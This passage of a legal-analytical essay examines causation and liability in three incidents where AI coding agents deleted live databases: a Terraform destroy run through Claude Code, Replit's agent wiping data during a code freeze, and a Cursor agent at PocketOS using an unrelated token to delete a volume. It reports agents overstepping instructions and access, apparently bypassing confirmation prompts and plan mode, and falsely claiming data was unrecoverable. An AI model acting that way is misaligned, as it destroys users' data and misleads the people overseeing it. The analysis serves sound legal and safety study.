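| Relying on snapshots tied to the database | Grigorev's, under AWS's default settings | The same outage, but a quick recovery |

Most of these steps, including the unpacking, pass the but-for test. Grigorev says in the Rootly interview that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unzipped the production state file into the working folder and then run `destroy`, because he knows exactly what that does. He says this to explain why he does not blame Claude, but it is also evidence that using the agent made a difference. However, it is only his own estimate of what he would have done, and in the same interview he admits to being overconfident about Terraform.

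### Grigorev's verdict and his critics

"This incident was my fault," Grigorev wrote. He thought he had removed the last layer of safety by treating `plan`, `apply` and `destroy` as tasks he could delegate. He had also trusted backups without fully testing whether he could restore them, and had left the database too easy to delete. Afterwards he stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands. He now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself, and he keeps backups that do not depend on the database.

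Most critics agreed that Grigorev was to blame. One commenter in dsr12's discussion pointed out that Terraform separates `plan` from `apply` so that someone can check the plan before it runs. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* faulted him for giving wide permissions to what was in effect a subordinate. These criticisms are fair. Another commenter complained that he approved a command that "obviously nukes the DB", but this criticism is weaker because the command was dangerous only after the state file had changed.

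One commenter defended him, saying they doubted that anyone checks every step an agent takes as closely as their own work. Others replied that they did, or that they never let an agent touch live infrastructure. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people now rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". If that is common, many operators who switch off prompts would not have read them anyway.

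### If the operator would have approved anyway

Whether a missing prompt was a but-for cause of Grigorev's deletion depends on which prompt it was. He saw that the first plan was wrong and stopped it within moments, so he would probably have refused a prompt to apply it. Without the duplicates there would have been no clean-up and no `destroy`, which makes that missing prompt a but-for cause. A prompt before the unpacking might also have alerted him. But a prompt that showed only `terraform destroy` would probably have changed nothing, because he had already seen the proposal and found it sensible.

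Terraform's own confirmation step would have been more useful, because it lists the resources that the command will remove. But Grigorev's timeline refers to an "auto-approve command", which suggests that the agent bypassed this step. An agent can also answer the confirmation prompt itself, as a commenter in dsr12's discussion noted.

A harder case is an operator who approves everything without looking. Suppose a bug in the harness stops a prompt from appearing, the agent deletes a client's database, and the client sues both the developer and the operator. The developer argues that the operator would have clicked "approve" anyway. The operator argues that reading carefully would not have helped, because no prompt appeared. Both arguments succeed under the but-for test, so the client recovers nothing.

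Legal scholars have long debated a problem with the same structure as the approval case. In the usual version, a car rental company fails to repair a car's brakes, the driver never tries to use them, and the car hits a pedestrian. Enno Fischer's *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers* models it with two rules: the brakes operate only if the company has repaired them and the driver applies them, and the pedestrian is hit unless the brakes operate.

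| Sound brakes, or a working prompt | Driver brakes, or operator reads | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes (what happened) |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

The but-for test corrects one failure at a time, so it compares the first row only with the second and third. The harm occurs in all three. It doesn't occur in the last row, where both failures are corrected.

The real case, *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), was less tidy because the evidence about the brakes was in "irreconcilable conflict". Some of it suggested that the driver had sped across a crowded crossing without trying to brake. The trial judge had refused two jury instructions based on that version of events. The Supreme Court of Alabama held that the instructions stated the law correctly, reversed the judgment and sent the case back.

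In *Rethinking the Saunders braking case*, an email to fellow scholars, Wright (2025) concedes that he and others were wrong to say the company escaped liability because the injury would have happened anyway. Wright says the court held that the evidence was insufficient to prove the brakes defective. That is not quite right either, since the justices reversed because of the refused instructions. Either way, *Saunders* is weak authority for a developer who argues that nobody would have read the prompt.

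### Why scholars disagree about the brakes

The NESS test, which counts a condition as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of actual conditions, can assign causal responsibility to both parties. A speeding car and a driver who does not brake are enough to injure the pedestrian, even if the brakes work. A speeding car with broken brakes is also enough, even if the driver tries to brake. Each failure is necessary to one of these sets, so both are causes.

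Wright nevertheless counts only one of the two failures as a cause, the one that first interrupted the braking process. According to Enno Fischer, Wright argued in 2011 that this was the driver's failure, because the process never reached the faulty brakes. By 2022 he had changed his mind. In his 2025 email, he explains that a defect makes the braking process fail before the driver does anything: "You cannot cause the failure of an already failed causal process." On this view, the missing prompt would be the cause and the operator's inattention would not, since nobody can read a prompt that never appears.

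Enno Fischer doubts that either failure comes first. Wright had compared the case to a fielder who catches a ball heading towards a second fielder and a window behind them. Most people would say the first fielder saved the window. But if a brick wall stands between the fielder and the window, the window was never in danger, and Fischer thinks broken brakes are more like the wall. He treats the two failures as equal unless further evidence separates them. For example, if the driver could have steered around the pedestrian, the driver's conduct alone would be the cause. An operator who could have interrupted the agent without a prompt, as Grigorev did during the first `apply`, would be in a similar position.

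Others think the facts cannot settle the matter. David Fischer (1992), in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*, argues that courts must consider policy to deal satisfactorily with multiple sufficient causes and with omissions whose effects are almost impossible to prove. A missing prompt can raise both problems at once. Enno Fischer reports that Jane Stapleton also favours a policy solution, while another scholar, Abrams, denies that the omissions in the braking case are factual causes at all.

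The careless approver differs from the driver because the driver did fail to brake, whereas an operator who never saw a prompt did not fail to read it. "The operator would have approved" is a prediction, and the NESS test counts only conditions that actually existed. To rely on that prediction, the developer would need evidence of an existing habit, such as a record of approvals given within a second. Without such evidence, the missing prompt is a more plausible cause than the operator's carelessness.

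The problem is easier when the same person switched off the prompts and would have ignored them anyway. Under Broadbent's rule, we compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had met their duty. An operator's duty to supervise an agent presumably includes both seeing its dangerous commands and reading them, so the operator cannot use one lapse to excuse the other. If an operator who read the command carefully would have stopped it, the failure to supervise caused the loss.

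### What makes a set "sufficient"

The NESS test gives clear answers only if people agree on which sets of conditions are sufficient, and Halpern objects that Wright never defines "sufficient". In an example Halpern takes from Wright, Pamela drinks tea that Claire has poisoned, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for Pamela's death, so the test seems to count the poisoning as a cause. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern replies that this makes the set no more sufficient, because anyone who drinks the tea will end up dead either way. He also asks where the additions would stop, since Pamela must also have no immunity to the poison and take no antidote.

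Wright had given a fuller definition in 2001, under which a set of conditions is sufficient when it completely satisfies a causal generalisation. A fire that arrives too late does not qualify, because the generalisation requires a house that is still standing. This matches common sense, but it relies on everyone knowing the right generalisations. Halpern also complains that Wright does not define what a causal law is.

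Halpern's second objection, which he considers less serious, is that the test has no rule for which events may enter the set. If one doctor's failure to treat a patient counts, the same failure by ninety-nine other doctors might count too. Similarly, if a missing prompt can be a cause of a deletion, then perhaps the absence of each colleague who might have been watching can be one too. Halpern would have people list in advance the events they are considering.

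*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) supplies the missing definition using a causal model, which is a set of variables connected by equations. A set of conditions is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome follows whatever values the other variables take. A condition is a direct cause if it actually occurred and belongs to a sufficient set that would not be sufficient without it. An indirect cause leads to the outcome through a chain of direct causes. Applied to Enno Fischer's two rules, this definition makes both the defective brakes and the failure to brake causes of the injury, because each is enough to keep the brakes from operating.

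Beckers found that allowing chains produces an absurd result. Two assassins aim at the same victim. The first holds fire and the second kills the victim. If the first had fired, the victim would have collapsed and the second bullet would have missed. Holding fire let the second bullet hit, so a chain runs from the first assassin's restraint to the death, and the restraint counts as a cause. Beckers therefore requires that there be an alternative action that would not have caused the outcome by the same route or part of it. Firing would also have killed the victim, by part of the same route, so holding fire no longer counts as a cause. Both failures in the car case still count as causes, because neither repairing the brakes nor applying them would have helped to cause the injury.

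*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) formalises the test differently, by tracking events over time, and proves that its computer program gives exactly the answers its definition requires. In its example, two factories each discharge enough waste to leave a village without drinking water. A factory that discharges hours before the other is the only cause, but both are causes if they discharge together. The method therefore handles the kind of timing problem that Pamela's tea raised. However, it assumes that the same actions always have the same results, whereas a coding agent can respond differently to the same request.

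These repairs give "sufficient" a precise meaning, but the answer still depends on the model. Enno Fischer builds another model of the car in which brakes "fail" only if somebody presses the pedal. Under a formal NESS test, the driver is then the only cause. Fischer thinks this model misdescribes the case, since faulty brakes are faulty whether or not anyone uses them. Halpern regards the dependence on a model as a strength, because it makes people argue about which model best represents the facts. In the approval case, they would have to argue about whether a prompt that nobody reads is a safeguard.

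### What Grigorev's admission can prove

Grigorev's admission is good evidence of what he did and saw. He teaches Terraform and has little reason to invent a story in which he ignored sound advice and let an agent run without prompts, and an opponent in court could use those statements against him. His account of the unpacking of the archive is weaker evidence, because he did not notice it at the time and worked it out afterwards.

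His two accounts also differ on how much he authorised. In the post-mortem, he says he did not stop the agent from running `destroy`. In the Rootly interview, he recalls agreeing to it ("Let's nuke it"), but also says he had earlier told the agent not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. If he gave that instruction, he agreed only to a faster way of deleting the duplicates, and the agent went beyond what he had allowed. The session record would show what he wrote.

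Grigorev's statement that the deletion was "my fault" doesn't settle what caused it. He seems to accept responsibility partly as a ship's captain does in an example from Beckers, for everything that happens on board. When he announced the incident on X, he wrote that "Claude Code wiped our production database with a Terraform command" (quoted by deepakness in *Claude Code wiped entire production database*). The two statements are consistent, since the agent ran the command and he was in charge of the agent.

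Grigorev also cannot settle what other parties owe by blaming himself. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* lists Anthropic as the alleged developer, Grigorev as the deployer, and DataTalks.Club and its users as harmed. A student with a claim against Anthropic would not lose it because Grigorev blamed himself. He could not know what the company had learned in testing about agents running `destroy`, and it had not responded to Nolan by the time her article appeared. He also had less reason than most operators to blame the developer, because the data was recovered, no client was demanding compensation, and he wanted to keep using a tool that saved him time.

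Later reports add little independent support for Grigorev's explanation. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, attributes the deletion to "overreliance and insufficient safeguards". That is close to his explanation, and the entry cites his account as confirmation. Investigators who count such entries as separate findings would count his opinion more than once.

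## The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database after its user, Jason Lemkin, had ordered it to change nothing. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. Seven months later, by contrast, Grigorev agreed to the command that deleted his platform. When an agent disobeys its instructions, the people who gave it access can argue that this should relieve them of liability. Whether that argument works depends on the law of superseding cause.

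### Nine days of vibe coding

Replit sells a browser-based service for "vibe coding", in which customers describe the software they want in ordinary language and an agent writes it. The company also supplies the hosting and the database. It advertised itself as the safest place for vibe coding. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), its intended customers were people without technical training who wanted to make commercial software.

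Lemkin used Replit to build an app for a database of business contacts. He liked it so much that he spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan in three and a half days. By the eighth day, he was trying to prevent what he called "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. He also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Software teams can enforce a freeze with settings that reject changes, but Lemkin could only type instructions into the chat, one of which was "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

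The agent nevertheless ran commands that deleted the production database, which contained records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin announced the loss on X on 18 July.

Many retellings mention eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* describes them as warnings against changing code during the freeze. In The Register's account, Lemkin mentioned them in a video about other errors, including a 4,000-record database the agent had filled with fictional people. Some or all of the warnings may therefore have been about invented data. This matters little for the deletion, because an order to make no more changes covers it.

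The usual explanation of why the agent deleted the data comes from the agent itself. In the exchange that Tom's Hardware reproduces, Lemkin asked it to confirm that it had wiped the database without permission during the freeze. The agent agreed, wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, and at Lemkin's request rated the damage at 95 out of 100. This confession is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible apology for almost any fault a user describes, and Lemkin had described this one in full. The agent also wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", as Fortune reports, although Lemkin had been building the app for only nine days. The empty queries are more useful because a log could confirm them. They suggest that the deletion was a failed attempt to repair something.

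### The false report about recovery

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. In a 19 July post quoted by The Register, he wrote that it had called a rollback (returning the app to an earlier saved state) impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He found that the rollback worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's quick-start guide had already described the feature as reversing "any database changes". The agent's false claim seems to have spread, since Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* still described a deletion "without warning or rollback".

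SaaStr and several news outlets called this an attempted cover-up. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a simpler explanation, that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Masad's explanation is more plausible for this particular statement, because a model that lacks the right document often guesses confidently, and it can do so without intending to hide anything.

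The deletion made the data unavailable, and the loss would have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent's false report and given up. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares situations like this to taking advice from a specialist. The client has a duty to question the advice, but can do so only if the adviser reveals how certain the advice is and where it came from. A user who gave up without opening Replit's guide would bear some of the blame. Replit would too, because its agent had presented a guess as a fact. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

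### What Replit changed

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable", said it "should never be possible", and offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). Replit then made three changes that correspond to different parts of the incident.

Replit's most important change was to separate the databases. In an announcement carried by the aggregator PulseAugur, Replit acknowledged that its apps had until then used a single database for both development and live customer data. Replit's *Development and production* now describes a setup in which the agent's sessions connect to a development database and the published app uses another. If the databases had been separate in July, the same command would have destroyed only test data, so the shared database was a but-for cause of the loss.

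On 1 August, Replit (2025) announced that the agent could read the company's documentation. This would probably have prevented the false report about recovery, but not the deletion. Replit also introduced Plan Mode, in which a customer can discuss work with the agent without changing any code. SaaStr doubted, with reason, that this was a true freeze. On 20 July the agent had broken another freeze seconds after SaaStr's founder posted that nobody could enforce one.

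### When a later act breaks the chain

American courts have long used the six factors in section 442 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* to decide whether a later act supersedes an earlier wrong. The Texas Supreme Court considered them in a case about a fatal fall on a drilling rig. Crown Derrick, the company assembling the rig's derrick, lacked the hardware to fit a safety gate at a ladder opening, so it strung ropes across the gap and left. Someone took the ropes down, and a worker named Paul Dew fell through. The company argued that removing the ropes was a superseding cause.

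The justices disagreed about that, but a majority held that the appeals court had wrongly overturned the jury's verdict against the company. The jury had put 80% of the fault on others. Justice Brister (2006), in *Dew v. Crown Derrick Erectors, Inc.*, called the six factors "broad and rather amorphous" and thought they would not have helped the jurors. The factors are still a useful checklist for a defendant who blames an agent's disobedience.

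| Factor in section 442 | Applied to the deletion |
|---|---|
| Whether the later force brought about a different kind of harm from the one the earlier negligence would have caused | No. Lost data is the usual harm from careless access |
| Whether the later event seems extraordinary in hindsight | Doubtful. The agent had already ignored earlier freezes |
| Whether it operated independently of the situation the defendant created | No. The agent used the access that the defendant had supplied |
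| Whether it was due to a third person's act or failure to act | Only if software counts as a person |
| Whether that person's act was wrongful and makes them liable to the victim | There is no such person |
| How culpable that person was | There is no such person |

Three of the six factors presuppose a human being, and the other three mostly favour the victim. The dissenting justices in *Dew*, who were more sympathetic to the company, added that the earlier negligence must have run its course before the later event. But the shared database was still connected to the agent when the deletion command ran.

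Two further rules narrow the defence. Under section 448, as Open Casebook summarises it, a crime or careless act by someone else is not a superseding cause if it was a foreseeable consequence of the defendant's negligence. Under section 449, the same is true if the likelihood of that act was what made the defendant negligent. In the 1948 English case *Stansbie v Troman*, for example, a decorator working alone in a house went out and left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in. The decorator could not avoid liability by blaming the thief, because the risk of theft was the reason he should have locked the door.

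Section 449 refers to the acts of a third person, so a defendant might object that it does not cover software. But § 302 of the same *Restatement*, reprinted in Recreation Law's *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302* (2020), defines negligence more broadly. Conduct can be negligent because of the foreseeable action of a person, "an animal, or a force of nature", or because it starts or continues a force that keeps operating. If the decorator is liable for a foreseeable theft, it would be odd to release a person who created the risk of a foreseeable software failure.

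Section 34 of the newer *Restatement (Third)* replaces the list of factors with a single test of whether the harm resulted from the risks that made the earlier conduct wrongful. Giving an agent write access to live data during development is careless because the agent might alter or delete that data, which is the harm that occurred. Under this test, the agent's disobedience matters only as evidence of what people should have expected.

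Some scholars still want a separate rule for later acts. Wright, in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, treats superseding cause as a limit on responsibility distinct from the limit based on risk.

### Can software disobey?

Hart and Honoré give the best-known reason for treating later human acts differently. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), they argue that a free, deliberate and informed human act, intended to exploit a situation someone else created, normally breaks the causal chain. In one of their examples, someone throws a lighted cigarette into dry bracken. If an ordinary breeze carries the flames into a forest, the smoker caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying out and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it.

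A defendant could argue that the agent was more like the stranger than the breeze. No human chose to delete Lemkin's records. Wind does not respond to orders, whereas the agent issued the deletion command despite an order not to change anything, and could repeat that order afterwards. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, similarly argues that an AI agent is an actor with certain skills and no longer a mere tool.

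The analogy fails on Hart and Honoré's own terms, because nothing suggests that the agent meant to exploit anything. It seems to have misread empty query results and botched a repair. Hart and Honoré's principle concerns deliberate acts, so a human assistant who wiped the records by the same mistake would not have broken the causal chain either. The agent was also working on Lemkin's app with Lemkin's access, whereas the stranger with the petrol had no connection to the smoker.

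A stronger version of the argument would need an agent that understood the harm and chose it. Philosophers disagree about whether software could ever do this. Even if it could, section 449 would still apply, because someone who carelessly fails to guard against a crime can still be liable when another person deliberately commits it. In the Denver taxi case, the Colorado Supreme Court described a lower court applying much the same principle to intentional wrongs. A court could therefore reject the disobedience defence without deciding whether an agent can understand and choose harm.

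### Employees, animals and machines

Employers are usually liable for employees who disobey instructions while doing their jobs. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to obstruct a rival's bus and damaged it. The company had given its drivers written instructions not to do this, but it was still liable because the driver was carrying out its business, however badly. If the same rule applied to Replit's agent, a written freeze would not protect whoever stood in the employer's place from liability, because the agent was still building the app.

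An employer can escape liability if the employee abandons the job for private purposes, which lawyers call a "frolic". A courier who makes a short detour for lunch is normally still at work, but one who drives to another city to visit friends is not. Courts would struggle to find a frolic in Lemkin's session, because an agent has no private purposes.

The law on animals offers another comparison, since an animal can ignore its owner's commands without doing anything wrong. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that the owner of a domestic animal is strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, if the owner knows or has reason to know that it is abnormally dangerous. The owner's knowledge is therefore crucial, and Lemkin already knew that Replit ignored instructions. On 18 July he wrote that he had been eager to return to it "despite it constantly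 ignoring code freezes", in a post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*. The comparison has limits, since nobody designs an animal, whereas Replit decided what its agent could reach and could change that for every customer at once.

A machine fault is the closest comparison. If a lift falls because its brake fails, the failure is not treated as an independent decision by the brake that releases the manufacturer or the building's owner from responsibility. Courts ask whether the lift was defective and whether the owner maintained it properly. But Replit's agent did not break as a brake does, because language models sometimes produce unexpected commands when they are working normally. Herbosch acknowledges that the usual distinction between a design defect and a manufacturing defect does not fit AI neatly, and suggests treating inadequate training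 data as a manufacturing defect.

Natural forces do not automatically excuse a defendant either. An Ohio trial court dismissed a woman's claim against a saloon, where a windblown umbrella had hit her in the face, because it considered the accident an unforeseeable "act of God". The appeals court, in an opinion by Presiding Judge Byrne (2026), reversed that ruling and sent the case back. If foreseeability remains an open question for a gust of wind, a defendant who calls an agent's command unforeseeable should not expect an easy dismissal.

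### Programs as instruments

The word "agent" can be confusing, because in law an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. Mukherjee and Chang point out that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* defines agency as a relationship between two "persons". Software is not a person, so it can't be an agent in this sense or an employee.

Comment e to section 1.04 of that *Restatement*, published in 2006, treats computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the consequences for the user are the same as if any other instrument had malfunctioned. The comment was written with much simpler software in mind, and it limits this position to "at present". But its reason, that a principal and an agent must both be able to hold rights and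 owe duties, still applies.

This matters when software acts outside its user's instructions. A human agent has limited authority, and a principal can sometimes disown a contract that the agent had no authority to make. An instrument has no authority to exceed, so a user who says "I never authorised the deletion" has described a malfunction, and the court would go on to ask who should have prevented it. The comment does not make users automatically liable for every malfunction, since a careful driver is not normally liable for a brake failure that nobody could have detected.

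It is also unclear whose instrument Replit's agent was. Lemkin gave it tasks, but Replit hosted it, chose its tools and connected it to the database. A rule written for a program on somebody's own computer does not cover how to divide responsibility between two parties who use the same program at once.

### Does autonomy weaken the link to humans?

Mukherjee and Chang think these older categories are breaking down. They argue that liability for AI has depended on the user's control over the output and the developer's ability to foresee harm, and that courts can cope if at least one of these is stable. Modern agents weaken both, because their behaviour is partly random, changes with the user's input and adapts to new situations. Human and machine contributions can then become impossible to separate. One result is what the scholar Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest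 human takes the blame for a decision they barely controlled.

Krook similarly concludes that when an agent goes beyond its instructions and commits a crime, there may be nobody to hold responsible, because neither the user nor the developer could have predicted what it would do. This "responsibility gap" is more plausible in criminal law, which often requires a guilty mind, than in a negligence claim, which requires only a failure to take reasonable care.

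Herbosch, by contrast, thinks that tort law can cope with unpredictability, since AI mostly resembles other products. Another reply, which Yao attributes to Anat Lior, is that AI systems' failures to follow human aims are foreseeable as a class even when no one can foresee a particular failure. People use agents so that they do not have to specify every step, and in handing over that choice they accept the risk that some steps will be bad. It is therefore strange to call a bad step an unforeseeable intervention. Yao agrees that Lior's point helps establish a duty of care but thinks it does not settle how to divide fault between the user and the developer.

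Lior's argument fits the Replit deletion better than Mukherjee and Chang's point about inseparable contributions, which is strongest for something like a hiring system whose bias could have come from its training data, its settings or months of use. In Lemkin's case, an agent ran destructive commands against one database through a connection that Replit had set up. One can see which safeguard was missing without untangling the agent's reasoning. The scholars who see a gap also want victims to be compensated. Mukherjee and Chang favour strict liability for developers and the firms that deploy AI in high-risk settings, and Krook proposes strict liability for users where a risk is common knowledge. California has already barred defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a standalone defence.

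Yao offers a compromise that applies the older categories by analogy. If an agent drops the user's goal and adopts another, its conduct is like an employee's frolic, so the user is not liable and the developer is liable for a defective product. If the agent still pursues the user's goal but by means the user never approved, the user resembles someone who hires an independent contractor. The user is then generally not liable for methods they neither controlled nor knowingly approved, and the developer or deployer that gave the agent such wide powers can be liable.

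Lemkin's case seems to belong to the second type, since the agent was apparently trying to fix his app. The analogy is inexact because a human contractor who causes damage can be sued and software cannot. Yao assigns liability to the developer instead, which is sensible as policy but goes beyond the contractor rule.

### The platform and the user

Lemkin got his data back and did not need a court to divide the loss. But suppose a company listed in the database had paid SaaStr to keep its profile online and lost business while the records were missing. That company might sue both Replit and SaaStr.

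If a court found Replit careless, it would be for connecting a development agent to live customer data with no technical way of stopping it. This created the very risk of such a deletion, so section 449 and section 34 would both prevent Replit from blaming the agent. Replit might do better by blaming Lemkin, who kept working after the agent had ignored his freezes. His decision to continue was a later human act and certainly free, but it was only partly informed, because he knew that the agent disobeyed orders but not how much damage this could do. SaaStr wrote that "we never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database".

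*Proximate Cause Decoded* (Grady, 2002) describes when a second person's failure should end the first person's liability. The second person must owe the victim a duty of care, as an employer or doctor does, and must have seen the danger plainly and done nothing. Grady finds the case for releasing the first person more convincing when that person was trying their best. SaaStr might owe its paying customer such a duty, but a shared database that the user did not know about is not a plain danger. A jury would be more likely to assign SaaStr a share of the fault than to release Replit.

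SaaStr could not call Replit's design a superseding cause, because the design came first. It would have to argue that the agent's disobedience was extraordinary, which Lemkin's own posts make difficult. Its better defence is that it was not careless. It had bought a product sold as safe for people who could not program, and Replit offered no built-in way to keep development and live data apart. A reply on Replit's forum, *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, told a novice who wanted to protect live data that the platform did not directly allow separate databases. Some customers got around this by connecting a database from another company, but a beginner was unlikely to know to do that.

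If Lemkin had sued over permanently lost data, his decision to carry on would have reduced his damages under comparative fault, and Replit's terms of service might have limited them further. I would not expect his share of the fault to be larger than Replit's, because only Replit could fix the design that caused the problems he could see.

### A written freeze and a working credential

Lemkin's order did not limit what the agent could do, because the agent's database connection still allowed deletion. For the purpose of factual cause, that connection gave the agent permission to delete, regardless of what Lemkin had typed.

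The order did affect what Lemkin had agreed to. Yao suggests that a user who knowingly gives an agent more autonomy may bear more of the fault, if the choice was informed and specific. Lemkin had instead restricted the agent's autonomy, so Replit could not plausibly argue that he had consented to the deletion, or that he had accepted this risk merely by using an agent with access to the data. Yao's test is whether a harmful step fell within the agent's "granted permissions", but here the connection permitted the deletion and the chat did not. Between the user and the platform, the chat is better evidence of what the user allowed, because the connection was Replit's default, while the order was Lemkin's own and more specific.

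When an outsider suffers the loss, a written order is instead a precaution, and a court would ask whether it was good enough. The ropes on the drilling rig were a similar precaution. Crown Derrick had evidence that they met safety regulations, but anyone could take them down, and a gate would have been harder to remove. The jury still gave the company a share of the fault. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that software development "should never rely on AI guardrails alone".

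How far a user can reasonably rely on a written order also depends on whether the agent has obeyed earlier ones. It was reasonable for a new customer with no stronger control available to rely on the first freeze. After the agent had ignored several, another typed order was much weaker protection, and a careful user would have copied the data elsewhere or stopped. Replit has since made the agent's sessions connect to a development database by default. A customer who now deliberately gives the agent a production credential has made a choice that Lemkin never made, and would find it harder to blame the platform in court.

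## The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, it lost its live database through a combination of products from three suppliers, whereas in Lemkin's case Replit supplied the agent, the hosting and the database. Each of PocketOS's suppliers could point to something that another company, or PocketOS itself, had done. The usual tests of causation count all of these contributions as causes, so they cannot settle how to divide the loss.

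### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

The coding tool was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS rented its servers and storage from Railway, a cloud hosting company. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the software. It ran into mismatched login credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is Railway's name for a virtual disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an access token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services.

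The agent then sent one request to Railway's API (application programming interface), which other programs use to give Railway instructions. The request contained the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Nine seconds later the live database was gone, along with the backups that PocketOS kept through Railway.

It is less clear why a task on the test system destroyed live data. The agent wrote in its confession, which is weak evidence, that it had not checked whether the two environments shared a volume. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion of Crane's post concluded that PocketOS had attached the same volume to both. If so, giving each environment its own volume would also have saved the database. The agent might instead have used the wrong identification number. Railway's records of which services used the volume could settle this.

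### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Railway gave its account the following Tuesday in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which concedes Crane's main complaint that the API deleted volumes immediately, with no way to undo it. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. In a statement quoted by Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "legacy endpoint", an older part of the API that lacked the 48-hour delay.

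Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", with permission to do anything. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He admitted that the token creation process did not make these options obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

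Railway is right that narrower tokens existed, but using one might not have saved the database. Railway's project tokens restrict where a token works, and Abdelwahab describes no limit on what it can do there, except in a login system meant for third-party apps. If Crane was managing web addresses for the live service, he needed a token that worked in the live environment, and that token might still have been able to delete a live volume. A token restricted to web addresses would have prevented the loss, but Railway does not seem to have offered one.

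Crane was understandably wrong about the backups, because Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. But the company also kept "disaster backups" at another site, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. A reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms that Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

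### Did anyone have to approve it?

Cursor and Anthropic have been much quieter. Leib asked both companies for comment, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that Anthropic had not yet replied to its request. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted that neither company seemed to have addressed its part in the deletion. Cursor's silence is the larger problem for an investigator because its harness determined whether a human had to approve the command.

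According to Cursor's documentation page *Terminal*, as of May 2026 the agent by default ran commands in a sandbox that blocked network access. A user could switch network access on, but the default list of permitted sites did not include Railway's. When the sandbox blocked a command, the user could skip it, run it anyway or approve it for future use. Under a different setting, "Run Everything", the agent never asked for approval. If the same defaults applied in April, the request should not have reached Railway unless someone had approved it or loosened the settings, or the sandbox had failed. Crane's post does not mention which settings PocketOS used.

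A Hacker News commenter quoted a later post in which Crane wrote that the agent "wasn't autonomous" and was in plan mode. By Crane's account, Cursor marketed this mode as limiting the agent to reading until a human approved its plan. If the agent was in plan mode, PocketOS was relying on a restriction that Cursor's software failed to enforce. Such a failure is possible, although another commenter thought Crane's claim had to be an exaggeration. In the Cursor forum thread *I can't believe this bug is back again*, a user reported that the agent had left plan mode even though the switch "was rejected". A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, said the company was already tracking this class of bug.

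### What PocketOS and its customers lost

One has to define the harm before asking what caused it. The deletion left PocketOS's customers without the records they had entered over the previous three months. Railway recovered these on the Sunday, apparently in full, so the records were unavailable for about two days but not permanently lost. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, inaccurately describes the harm as a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". Thirty hours was roughly the time that had passed when Crane wrote his post, and by then PocketOS was running again on a three-month-old backup.

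The deletion caused harm during those two days. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. A claim could therefore cover business lost over the weekend and the cost of the emergency work, but not the value of the data.

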